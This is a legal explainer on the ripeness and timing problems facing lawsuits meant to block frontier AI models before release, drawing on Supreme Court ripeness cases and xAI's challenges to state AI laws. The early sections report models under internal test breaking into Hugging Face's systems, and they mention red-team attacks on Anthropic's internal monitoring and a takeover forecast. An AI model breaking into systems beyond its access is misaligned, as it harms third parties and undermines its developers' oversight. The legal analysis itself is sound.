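# Ripeness and the timing problem in lawsuits to stop frontier AI models before release

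## What is the timing problem in suing over an unreleased AI model?

American courts decide only disputes that are already concrete and that a ruling can still affect. Both limits are obstacles to a lawsuit that aims to stop a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If the plaintiff sues before the company releases the model, a judge may say that nobody knows yet whether it will hurt anyone, but waiting may allow harm that no court order can reverse.

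The timing problem is older than AI, but it became a practical problem for AI companies in 2026. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. In November, four nonprofits asked a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

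### From plan to release

Every frontier model starts as a plan, in which a developer decides how much computing power to use, on what data, and towards what abilities. Outsiders seldom hear of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) classes advance word of a new training run as sensitive business information. At this stage, companies mostly talk in public about their ambitions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Nobody could work out from a goal like that which model would reach it or whom that model might injure.

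Training comes next. The developer's computers process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. During training, even the developer can only estimate what the finished model will be able to do, and the public often does not know that training is under way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers who work in secret and announce a model only on release put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent.

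Testing follows, and according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. A few outsiders get access during this period. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses in it. They also mention that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their safety filters. This work is useful, but it gives a would-be plaintiff no evidence. Testing can also harm people outside the company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models under internal test, including a prototype it never meant to release, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

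Internal use, in the broad sense, is any use a developer makes of a model it has not released, including testing. It goes beyond testing when staff use the model for everyday work. Kwon and Casper point out that employees may have versions without the usual refusals and may let them read the company's code or launch training runs. Customers, independent researchers, journalists and rivals all produce information about a released model, but almost none of them can do so for a model used only inside the company.

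State law requires limited disclosure. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, also from 2025, requires similar summaries and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. But as Kwon and Casper read the two statutes in January 2026, the summaries are confidential, so the public knows less than the regulator. On their reading, the developer also need not hand over the test data behind the summaries, and no independent party checks them, so the regulator knows less than the developer.

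Plaintiffs are left to rely on leaks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and colleagues who no longer believe that anyone can release them safely. The report may well prompt lawsuits, but a plaintiff would have difficulty proving anything with it because the sources are unnamed.

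A developer releases a model by making it available outside the company, either as a hosted service, which customers reach over the internet while the model stays on the developer's computers, or as downloadable weights, which anyone can copy and keep. Either way, outsiders can finally test the model themselves, so good evidence becomes available at about the time when an order against release is no longer much use.

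### Injunctions, and why damages fall short

These plaintiffs want an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, distinguishes three kinds. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order in an emergency, sometimes before hearing the other side. A preliminary injunction, which Florida calls a temporary injunction, restrains a party while the case goes on. A permanent injunction usually comes after a trial, as part of the final judgment. For an unreleased model, the preliminary injunction matters most, because a developer can train, test and release a model in less time than many lawsuits take to reach trial.

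To get a preliminary injunction, the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win in the end, that it faces an injury money could not repair, that refusing the order would do more harm than granting it, and that the order would not damage the public interest. The court may also require a bond large enough to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be unjustified, which a nonprofit suing a company that earns billions from its models might be unable to afford. The Federal Judicial Center notes that courts refuse injunctions to plaintiffs who delay suing without good reason, so a plaintiff who waits to gather better evidence must be able to justify the delay.

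Damages, the more usual remedy, are money paid for harm already done, which works well enough for a dented car. *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions* (Boudreaux, 2025) describes the old principle that courts should favor injunctions where damages would be inadequate. Catastrophic harm is about as clear a case of inadequacy as one could construct, because money does not bring back the dead. The defendant and its insurers may also be unable to pay the judgment. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite a securities filing of November 2026 in which, by their account, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

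A plaintiff who sues in federal court before anything has gone wrong also faces a legal obstacle, because they can seek little except an injunction. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about misleading credit files, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a risk of future harm can support a suit for an injunction if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial. It was persuaded by the argument that risk alone cannot support a suit for damages. Lawyers call a suit to prevent feared harm a *quia timet* suit, from the Latin for "because he fears".

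### Standing, ripeness and mootness

Before a judge considers any of this, the dispute has to be justiciable, meaning that it meets the conditions for a court to decide it. Chemerinsky's *The Federal Judicial Power* lists five justiciability doctrines, including a ban on advisory opinions, which are legal advice given where there is no real dispute. The three that concern timing are standing, ripeness and mootness.

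Suppose a developer buys an old row house, and tearing it down would crack the wall it shares with the house next door.

Standing concerns who may sue: the plaintiff needs a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The Fourth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, put this more bluntly in a question borrowed from the Supreme Court: "What's it to you?" The neighbor has an answer to that question, but an admirer of old houses who lives three states away and has never seen this one does not.

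Ripeness concerns whether a suit comes too early. If a property developer has told a neighbor only that it might renovate, demolish, or sell a building, a suit to stop the demolition would rest on events that may never happen, and a court would likely dismiss it. Once the developer has hired a crew to demolish the building on Monday morning, the same suit is ripe.

Mootness is the opposite problem, in which a ruling would come too late. If the crew demolishes the house while the judge is still reading the papers, there is no demolition left to forbid, and the request for an injunction is moot. The neighbor can still claim money for the cracked wall, and for that kind of damage money may be enough.

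Standing and ripeness overlap when a suit comes early. Speculative injuries usually fail for lack of standing, as Quimbee's *Other Article III Justiciability Doctrines* explains, while ripeness more typically comes up when someone challenges a law or regulation before the government has enforced it. A judge who thinks the neighbor has sued too soon could dismiss the case either because the injury is not imminent or because the dispute is not ripe. The same applies to a plaintiff who fears harm from a model still in training.

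A lawsuit to stop a house demolition is much easier to time than one to stop the release of a frontier model. Demolition involves a permit application, a fence and a machine parked in the street, so an attentive neighbor can sue after the permit is issued and before the work begins. People who could be affected by a frontier model see few such signs before its release.

### Agencies and companies, federal and state courts

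Much of the modern law of ripeness comes from suits against government agencies, especially *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), in which drug companies challenged a federal labeling rule before anyone had enforced it against them. The doctrine suits these cases because courts normally review final agency action, a completed decision with legal consequences, which has a text and a date. The plaintiff is also often a business that must follow the rule, so it knows what compliance would cost.

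A company does not make a final decision in the way an agency does. It can postpone a release, add safeguards or drop the model, and in most cases it does not have to tell anyone. The people who sue it are usually outsiders guessing at its plans. They also need a different legal basis, because the statutes that let people challenge agency decisions do not apply to private firms. The California plaintiffs rely on a state law against unfair competition.

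The choice of court matters as much as the choice of defendant. Article III of the Constitution confines federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies", and federal judges derive standing, mootness and at least part of ripeness from that phrase. State courts follow their own constitutions, and some state high courts even issue advisory opinions, which federal courts have refused to do since George Washington's presidency. After the *TransUnion* decision made federal standing harder to show, the law firm BCLP wrote in its piece *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that it expected some suits without a real-world injury to move to state courts. Florida and the nonprofits both sued in state court, but that doesn't remove the timing problem. Many states have their own standing and ripeness rules, and a state judge may be just as reluctant to rule on a forecast.

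### The argument in three premises

Put as an argument, the timing problem runs as follows.

1. Before release, the harm from a model is ordinarily too uncertain for a court to judge.
2. After release, the harm may be impossible to undo.
3. No event on the way to release makes the harm certain enough to judge while leaving enough time to prevent it.

If all three are true, no court can ever hear the case at a useful moment.

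Part of the uncertainty before release is whether the model will be released at all. The prototype in the Hugging Face break-in was never going to reach the public. Mills reports a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and Anthropic says that it may slow down or hold back. A plaintiff could therefore sue to block a release that would never have happened. However, *TransUnion* requires an imminent and substantial risk rather than certainty, and how much evidence that takes is open to argument.

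How irreversible a release is depends on its form and on the harm. A developer can switch off a hosted service but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and switching off a service does nothing about a pathogen already made with its help. Some forecasters think release is the wrong deadline. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that, for a model capable of taking over, anyone who waits for public deployment will probably be too late, because the decisive events will have happened inside the company. An injunction against release alone would not reduce that danger. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded something similar, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

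The third premise is the most open to dispute because it covers every event between the first plan and the release, so one good counterexample would defeat it. Courts have also shown some impatience with rules that treat a claim as premature until it is too late to bring. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers*, New Jersey's attorney general demanded donor names from a network of pregnancy centers. A federal trial court held that the network's challenge was unripe until a state court enforced the demand. The law review article *Prudence or Abdication?* says the trial court acknowledged that the state ruling would then probably bar the federal claim. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the network had standing and that its case was ripe, as Inverse Condemnation's *SCOTUS Gives Takings Ripeness Hints in First Amendment Opinion* (2026) reported. The comparison is limited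 because the network had received a subpoena with a deadline, while the public receives no formal notice of a training run.

Whether there is a time when a lawsuit over an AI model is neither too early nor too late depends on the defendant, the court and the kind of harm. An agency that licensed frontier models would issue dated decisions that people could sue over, but a company can release a model the same day it announces it. A federal judge has to find an imminent injury before the case can proceed, while a state judge may have more flexibility. A plaintiff who fears another break-in like the one at Hugging Face can cite that incident, but one who fears human extinction has to ask a judge to act on predictions, some of which the defendants made themselves.

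## How did Abbott Laboratories set the ripeness test, and how has it changed?

The ripeness test that federal courts use began with a dispute over drug labels. In 1962 Congress required makers of prescription drugs to print each drug's "established name" (roughly, its generic name) prominently on the label, in type at least half as large as the trade name. Congress wanted doctors and patients to know that many well-known brands were identical to much cheaper drugs. The Commissioner of Food and Drugs, who heads the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then wrote a regulation requiring labels and advertisements to include the established name every time they used the trade name.

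Thirty-seven manufacturers sued, along with a trade association whose members made more than 90% of the country's prescription drugs. They argued that the Commissioner had no authority to issue the "every time" rule. They were subject to the rule, but the government had not yet enforced it against them, so their suit was a pre-enforcement challenge. A trial judge ruled for the companies. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed without considering whether the rule was lawful. It concluded that the drug statute did not authorize pre-enforcement suits and that no actual controversy existed yet.

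### Fitness and hardship

In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court disagreed with the Third Circuit by five votes to three. Justice Harlan, writing for the majority, first asked whether Congress had forbidden such suits and found no persuasive evidence that it had.

Harlan treated ripeness as a separate question. Courts have discretion over whether to grant injunctions and declaratory judgments (rulings that state the parties' rights without ordering anyone to do anything), and he gave two reasons to withhold them when a case comes too early. Waiting keeps judges out of "abstract disagreements over administrative policies", and it protects agencies from interference until they have made a formal decision whose effects the challengers can feel. To decide whether a case was ripe, a court should weigh both the fitness of the issues, meaning whether a judge could properly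 decide them yet, and the hardship that waiting would cause the parties.

The labeling dispute was fit for decision because both sides agreed that it turned on a question of law, whether the statute let the Commissioner require the established name every time. Both had asked the trial judge to rule without a trial, and the government did not defend the rule on factual grounds. Waiting would not have helped a court determine what Congress meant in 1962. The regulation was also final agency action. The Commissioner had invited and considered comments and put the rule into effect on publication, and a government lawyer had told the trial court that the agency expected compliance.

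The rule caused hardship by forcing the companies either to comply or to risk criminal and civil penalties for selling misbranded drugs. Complying meant changing all their labels and advertisements, destroying printed stock and buying new type, for a rule that might be unlawful. Harlan added that drug companies depend on public confidence, so they might suffer severe and unnecessary harm if they could challenge the rule only by breaking it and defending themselves in court.

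The government called this mere financial expense and promised to bring only civil proceedings. Harlan accepted that a possible financial loss does not always give somebody standing, but the Commissioner had aimed this regulation at these companies in particular, and obeying it meant changing how they did business every day. The government had made its promise after the companies sued, and he did not think it could defeat a suit they had properly brought.

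The companies won only the right to have their challenge heard. Harlan did not decide whether the "every time" rule was lawful and sent that question back to the Third Circuit.

### The two cosmetics cases

On the same day, May 22, 1967, the Court decided two more cases about FDA regulations, both involving the Toilet Goods Association. Its members accounted for about 90% of American cosmetics sales. The association and a group of manufacturers had challenged four regulations on color additives in cosmetics, and the Court allowed the challenges to three of them to proceed.

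Cosmetics manufacturers could not yet challenge the regulation on inspections. If a manufacturer refused FDA inspectors free access to its plants, processes and formulas for color additives, the Commissioner could stop certifying its additives, and it could not lawfully sell cosmetics made with uncertified ones. In *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner*, Harlan (1967) agreed that the regulation was final agency action and that the association had raised a legal question. But he found the case unripe because nobody knew whether or when the FDA would order an inspection, or what reasons it would give. The FDA's authority to require one might depend on what enforcement problems it faced and how well it protected trade secrets, which a judge could assess better in a case about a specific inspection.

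The inspection rule also did not require the manufacturers to do anything in advance. They had been required to permit reasonable inspections since 1938. A company that turned an inspector away would at most have its certification service suspended, and it could promptly challenge the suspension through the agency and then in court. Harlan concluded that "no irremediable adverse consequences" would follow from waiting. In a footnote he conceded that a suspension might sometimes cause real hardship, depending on how many certified additives the company had in stock, how quickly the agency and the courts worked, and whether the company could get temporary protection. He gave this possibility little weight because the association had given him no information on these factors.

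The other three regulations widened the legal definition of a color additive, so that companies would need advance clearance for finished cosmetics such as lipstick, certain ingredients of hair dyes, and diluents, the substances manufacturers mix with a dye to make it usable. Harlan (1967), in *Gardner v. Toilet Goods Association*, held the challenge to these rules ripe. One company, Kolmar Laboratories, swore that the definition would cover more than 2,700 of its formulas, at a cost of about $7 million in listing fees and up to $42 million in testing. The court below had thought these figures very likely exaggerated, but Harlan reasoned that even a much smaller burden of paperwork, testing and recordkeeping would be substantial, and that a company that refused to bear it risked prosecution and seizure of its goods.

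The regulations in these cases were all final, and the companies framed all their objections as questions of law. The results differed mainly because the labeling and definition rules immediately forced companies to spend money or risk penalties, while the inspection rule let them carry on until an inspector arrived.

Justice Abe Fortas, joined by Chief Justice Earl Warren and Justice Tom Clark, agreed with Harlan that the inspection challenge was premature but thought the other suits were premature too. He reasoned that a manufacturer could ask for an exemption from the definition rules, and that the FDA could not take anyone to court without the Attorney General's agreement. He also doubted that a judge could decide in the abstract whether a diluent counts as a color additive.

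Fortas worried more about delay. The FDA had published the "every time" rule in June 1963, the companies had sued that September, and almost four years later the rule was still not in force. Harlan answered that filing a suit does not suspend a regulation, and that a court would surely refuse to postpone one if the government showed that delay would endanger public health. Fortas called this "cold comfort" and predicted that some federal judge would give in to the industry's cries of distress.

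His objection reveals a bias in the test that is important for suits against dangerous products. Hardship is easiest to prove for a company that must spend money to comply with a safety rule. The patients whom the rule protects have no labels to reprint and face no penalties, so to sue early they must show some other hardship.

### Ohio Forestry and the later chance to sue

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, ran into this difficulty in 1998, after suing the U.S. Forest Service over a management plan for the Wayne National Forest in southern Ohio. The plan opened 126,000 acres to possible logging and projected that loggers would cut about 8,000 of them over ten years, including about 5,000 by clearcutting or similar methods. The Sierra Club said this was too much logging. An appeals court agreed and saw no need to wait for a decision about a particular site.

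In *Ohio Forestry Association, Inc. v. Sierra Club* (1998), Justice Breyer ordered the case dismissed as unripe. He restated fitness and hardship as three considerations: whether delay would cause the plaintiffs hardship, whether a ruling would interfere with further work by the agency, and whether courts would benefit from more facts.

On hardship, Breyer explained that the plan was a precondition for logging and made it more likely, but gave nobody a right to cut trees. Before any logging, the Forest Service would have to choose a site and a harvesting method, check that the project fitted the plan, give affected people notice and a hearing, carry out an environmental analysis, and make a final decision that opponents could challenge within the agency and in court. The Sierra Club would therefore have "ample opportunity later to bring its legal challenge", when the harm was closer and more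 certain. The group argued that one suit against the plan would be cheaper than many suits over individual sites, but Breyer did not think that saving justified an early ruling.

The other two considerations also favored waiting. The Forest Service might still revise the plan, a real possibility because the agency often did not carry out its forest plans in full. The Sierra Club had already won administrative appeals against particular logging projects in the Wayne. To rule at once, a court would also have to work through an elaborate technical document about many parcels of land, with no logging proposal to focus on.

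Breyer's treatment of hardship depends on the steps between the plan and the logging. If Congress had required no notice, hearing or further decision before logging, a dismissal would have effectively ended the Sierra Club's case, because the group could not have sued again until the forest had been cut down.

The lack of a later chance to sue would count heavily toward hardship, but it might not make such a suit ripe. Breyer weighed hardship together with two other considerations, and those would not change, because the agency could still change its mind and the judge would still be short of facts. A court might accept that the plaintiff will never get another opportunity and still dismiss the case, on the grounds that a rushed ruling on a hypothetical may be wrong and that nobody can be sure the feared event will happen.

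Breyer's own reasons supply a good argument against that result. He defended ripeness on the ground that the disadvantages of a premature ruling "ordinarily outweigh" the expense of later litigation, even if the plaintiffs have to sue repeatedly. This assumes that later litigation is possible and would still be useful. If it would be impossible or useless, waiting means losing whatever the plaintiff wanted to protect, and the word "ordinarily" leaves a judge room to decide the other way. Harlan's reliance on the absence of irremediable consequences in the inspection case also supports this argument. Still, neither justice held that irreversible harm makes an otherwise speculative claim ripe.

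Breyer also described two kinds of claim that a plaintiff could bring immediately. One is a claim that an agency violated the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions but doesn't guarantee any particular outcome. An agency that skips the study has already broken the law, so a person injured by that failure can sue without waiting. Breyer wrote that such a claim "can never get riper".

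His other example was the Sierra Club's argument, raised too late for the Court to consider, that the plan would open trails to motorcycles without further review. The government's lawyer conceded that a suit over a plan "allowing motorcycles into a bird-watching area" would be justiciable immediately. Opening the trail requires no second decision, so a birdwatcher would have no reason to wait before suing. The release of a frontier model can resemble the motorcycle trail more than the timber sale, because no hearing has to take place between the announcement and the release. One difference is that the Forest Service had published its plan.

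### Contingent events

Two months before the forest case, the Court dismissed a suit from Texas because too many things had to happen before there would be anything to decide. A 1995 state law listed ten possible sanctions for school districts that failed to meet state standards. Two of the more severe sanctions let the state's education commissioner appoint a master or a management team with power to overrule the elected school board. The Voting Rights Act required Texas to get federal approval before changing anything that affected voting, and Texas asked a court to declare that these appointments would not count as such a change.

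In *Texas v. United States* (1998), Justice Scalia wrote that a claim is not ripe if it depends on future events that may not happen as expected or "may not occur at all." Before Texas could appoint anyone to oversee a school district, the district would have to fall below state standards, milder sanctions would have to fail, and the commissioner would have to judge the appointment necessary. Texas could not name a district where this was likely, and it told the Court it hoped never to use the power.

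Scalia would have dismissed the case even if an appointment had been more certain. Texas wanted a ruling that these sanctions could never affect voting, and he wrote that the justices lacked "sufficient confidence in our powers of imagination" to say so. He also thought Texas would lose little by waiting. Texas complained that federal approval took time, and officials had once spent 90 days approving a master for a district in Dallas County. Scalia replied that if Texas was so sure of its position, it should make the appointment without approval and defend itself if anyone sued.

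That advice suits a plaintiff who controls the event. Texas could have made its dispute concrete at any time by appointing somebody. People who fear what someone else will do cannot do this, so Scalia's chain of contingencies is a much more serious obstacle for them. A developer's lawyers could describe a similar chain for an unreleased model: the company must finish it, decide to release it, and do so without safeguards that would prevent the harm. How likely each step must be is largely a question of standing.

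In December 2020, the Supreme Court applied Scalia's test in *Trump v. New York* to a plan that a president had already announced. Donald Trump had directed officials to exclude immigrants without lawful status from the population count used to divide House seats among the states, and New York and other challengers sued. The unsigned opinion called the case "riddled with contingencies and speculation". Courthouse News reported that Trump had asked for the information only "to the extent practicable" and for the exclusion only "to the extent feasible", so nobody could predict how officials would carry out the policy. WABE's *Supreme Court Punts Census Case* adds that the administration did not know how many such immigrants there were or where they lived.

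The Court decided *Trump v. New York* six to three, with Breyer writing for the dissenters, according to SCOTUSblog. WABE reported that the three dissenters thought the record already showed the plan was illegal. The policy never took effect, because President Biden revoked the directive when he took office in January 2021. That supports the majority's caution, although a plaintiff might answer that an election had saved them. The president's stated wish did not make the case ripe, and a company's announced ambition for a model it has not yet built would be even weaker evidence.

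Uncertainty can also hurt people before anything happens, and companies have argued that this counts as hardship. The Supreme Court rejected one such argument in *National Park Hospitality Association v. Department of the Interior* (2003). A federal statute gives government contractors favorable procedures for settling disputes. The National Park Service issued a regulation declaring that the statute did not cover the businesses that run lodges, restaurants and gift shops in the parks. Their trade association sued, arguing that its members needed to know which procedures applied before they could price their bids.

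Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, treated the regulation as only a statement of the Park Service's opinion because the agency had no authority to administer the contracts statute. The regulation didn't order anyone to do anything, and a business could still use the statutory procedures when a dispute arose. Thomas also refused to count legal uncertainty as hardship. He reasoned that almost any business could price its deals better if it knew more about the law, so courts would soon be overwhelmed with requests for what were in effect advisory opinions.

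Thomas also found the issue unfit for decision, although it was purely legal and the regulation was final. The association and a concession company that supported it had based their arguments on features of particular kinds of contract, and the government acknowledged that the statute might cover some kinds, so a dispute over an actual contract would help the court decide. He relied partly on a standard from a 1978 nuclear-power case, under which a court considers whether more facts would "significantly advance" its ability to decide. A legal question and a final rule had been enough for fitness in the drug case, but after *National Park Hospitality*, as in the inspection case, a plaintiff could have both and still have to wait.

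### Constitutional and prudential ripeness

In these rulings, the Supreme Court gave different accounts of where the ripeness requirement comes from. In 1967 Harlan presented it mainly as a matter of good judgment in using discretionary remedies. By 2003 the Court was citing both Article III's limits on federal judicial power and "prudential reasons for refusing to exercise jurisdiction", meaning a court's own view that waiting is wiser. In the census case, the Court traced both standing and ripeness to Article III.

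The source of the ripeness requirement matters because a federal judge has no power to hear a case that Article III excludes, however urgent it is. Prudential ripeness is more flexible because a judge can weigh the hardship of waiting against the benefit of better facts, and Congress can tell courts to hear a challenge early. Breyer listed several statutes that do so, including the Clean Air Act and the Toxic Substances Control Act.

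In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court questioned whether prudential ripeness should exist. Ohio had made it a crime to tell certain lies in election campaigns. An anti-abortion group wanted to accuse members of Congress of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, and had already faced one complaint under the law, from Representative Steve Driehaus. Lower courts dismissed the group's challenge as unripe because no prosecution was under way. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Thomas wrote that the group faced a credible threat of enforcement, which was enough injury under Article III. He added that dismissing the case on prudential grounds alone would be "in some tension" with the principle that federal courts have a "virtually unflagging" duty to decide cases within their jurisdiction. The Court did not resolve that question because the group easily satisfied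 the fitness and hardship tests.

Opponents of prudential ripeness have used that passage ever since. Americans United for Life (2025), an anti-abortion organization, told the Court in a brief that the doctrine has no basis in the Constitution. The argument has force, because a judge who has jurisdiction but prefers to wait is in effect choosing which cases to hear. But two of Breyer's three considerations in the forest case, interference with the agency and the need for more facts, have little to do with whether the plaintiff faces an injury. If prudential ripeness disappeared, courts would have to address those concerns under another doctrine or stop considering them.

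Eliminating the Abbott Laboratories test would help a plaintiff who can prove an imminent injury but whose case still has some factual gaps, though not one who cannot prove the injury. It could also hurt plaintiffs, because the hardship part of the test lets a judge consider irreversible harm, and hardship cannot make up for a lack of jurisdiction.

The Supreme Court returned to early suits in First Choice, a dispute over New Jersey's subpoena to a network of pregnancy centers. The Third Circuit (2024) had treated ripeness as both a constitutional and a prudential requirement, and upheld the dismissal of the network's suit. According to Constitutional Law Reporter, the majority saw too little injury for the case to go ahead. *Prudence or Abdication?* emphasizes the prudential side of the ruling, which was that the network could still raise its constitutional claims in state court. Judge Stephanos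 Bibas dissented, seeing no difference between this case and *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities disclose their major donors.

When the case reached the Supreme Court, a state judge had told First Choice to respond to the subpoena but had not ordered it to hand over the records, the ABA Journal reported. New Jersey argued that the network had therefore suffered no concrete harm, but all of the justices disagreed. *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) explains that the subpoena burdened the network's freedom of association as soon as the attorney general issued it, because the demand would deter donors. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, called this a present injury, according to Constitutional Law Reporter.

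Once the Supreme Court found that the demand itself caused harm, it no longer mattered whether a state judge would enforce the demand. This reasoning helps any plaintiff who can show that a threat is already changing how people behave towards them, but it does much less for someone whose only injury lies in the future. On these accounts, the justices decided the case on present injury, so they did not need to settle the question about prudential ripeness that *Driehaus* had left open.

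Even a ripe case can fail before a court reaches its merits. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, expects the decision to encourage more federal challenges to state subpoenas, but notes that the ruling dealt with only one of the states' usual defenses. States can still argue that a federal court must not interfere with certain state proceedings (*Younger* abstention), or that an earlier state judgment bars the federal claim.

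| Case | Contingency | Hardship of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Abbott Laboratories* (1967) | None: the rule was in effect | Relabel now or risk penalties | Ripe |
| *Toilet Goods v. Gardner* (1967) | An FDA inspection order | Slight: prompt review later | Unripe |
| *Gardner v. Toilet Goods* (1967) | None: the rules already applied | Costly testing or risk of penalties | Ripe |
| *Texas v. United States* (1998) | A failing district and failed milder sanctions | Insubstantial: Texas could act first | Unripe |
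| *Ohio Forestry* (1998) | A decision to log a particular site | Slight: a later chance to sue | Unripe |
| *National Park Hospitality* (2003) | A dispute over a particular contract | Uncertainty in bidding: not enough | Unripe |
| *Driehaus* (2014) | A new complaint or prosecution | Stay silent or risk prosecution | Ripe |
| *Trump v. New York* (2020) | How far officials could exclude people | Feared loss of House seats: too speculative | Unripe |
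| *First Choice* (2026) | A court order enforcing the subpoena | Deterrent effect on donors | Ripe |

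## Does the ripeness test apply to a suit against a private AI company?

The Abbott Laboratories test applies only indirectly to a suit against an AI company. A developer's decision to train or release a frontier model is not final agency action, and Harlan's reason for protecting agencies from early interference does not apply to a private company.

A judge still needs a way to tell whether a private suit has come too early, and judges sometimes borrow the fitness and hardship tests to do this. The body of law the plaintiff sues under, such as contract, nuisance or consumer protection, largely determines how likely the future wrong must be.

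### Developers can sue before a law takes effect

When the AI company is the plaintiff, it can use the test much as the drug makers did. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI law before it took effect on June 30. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* explains that the law would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, with a penalty of $20,000 per violation. xAI argued that developing a model is expression, and that the law would force it to change its training data and the standing instructions it gives its models. Like the drug makers, it had to choose between altering its product and risking penalties.

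xAI got temporary protection without a ruling on any of this. Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the U.S. Justice Department, which had intervened on the company's side, in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case because legislators might replace the law. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred enforcement until the court had ruled on a motion that xAI had not yet filed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI would have 28 days to file it, or to amend its complaint, once Colorado adopted new rules or a new law.

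Colorado repealed the law on May 14, before xAI had to obey it. Its replacement, which covers automated decisions about consumers, takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The privacy group EPIC noted in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new version drops many of the provisions xAI had attacked, which could make some or all of its claims moot. The suit was still pending in early October, when Jordan Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that enforcement remained suspended and that the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on draft rules for October 26.

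xAI, now part of SpaceX and also known as SpaceXAI, has a second suit in California. It concerns AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, not SB 53, the state's frontier AI statute. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* dates the filing to December 29, three days before the first AB 2013 deadline. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. Developers must publish the summaries in the meantime.

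In Minnesota, xAI sued too late to get emergency relief. The state had banned "nudification" technology, which generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary ones, with penalties of $500,000 per violation from August 1, 2026. xAI filed its complaint on July 27 and asked for emergency relief two days later. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. In September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had not acted diligently and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

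The judge in Minnesota could hold xAI to a timetable because a law has a text, a signing date and an effective date. People who fear a frontier model have no such document to challenge and no deadline to look up.

The developers' early suits could widen this gap. Transformer reports that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger AB 2013 and the transparency provisions of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, opposes xAI in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that AI companies control nearly all information about how they build their systems. If xAI wins on broad grounds, outsiders may lose access to some of the facts they need to show that their own case is ripe.

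### When private parties may ask for an early ruling

Federal courts do hear early disputes between private parties. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *MedImmune, Inc. v. Genentech, Inc.* (2007). MedImmune, a drug company, had a license to use Genentech's patents. Genentech told MedImmune that it owed royalties on its most important product because a new patent covered it. MedImmune believed the patent was invalid, but if it refused to pay and was wrong, it could owe triple damages and lose the right to sell the drug. It paid under protest and sued for a declaration that it owed nothing.

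The lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning that there was no live dispute because Genentech had no cause to sue MedImmune as long as MedImmune kept paying. The Supreme Court reversed. Under a standard from a 1941 insurance case, it required a substantial controversy between parties with opposing legal interests, "of sufficient immediacy and reality" to justify a declaratory judgment. WilmerHale's *US Supreme Court Holds Courts May Hear Challenges by Patent Licensees* notes that the justices started from cases about threatened prosecution. Someone who obeys a law under threat of prosecution can still challenge it, and the Court gave the same right to a company that pays under threat of a ruinous lawsuit.

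In a footnote, Justice Scalia observed that one could describe the problem as standing or ripeness, and for ripeness he cited the hardship part of the Abbott Laboratories test. So hardship matters in some private disputes. But MedImmune's hardship was the familiar kind, in which someone else forces a costly choice on the plaintiff.

The *MedImmune* standard would suit a plaintiff who already has legal dealings with a developer. For example, a publisher whose license forbids a company to train on its archive could ask for a declaration if the company announced that it would do so anyway. Because the contract would define the parties' rights, the judge would not need to know what the finished model could do. But most people who fear a frontier model have no contract with its developer. Their interests conflict with the company's, but a court would ask which of their legal rights the release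 would violate.

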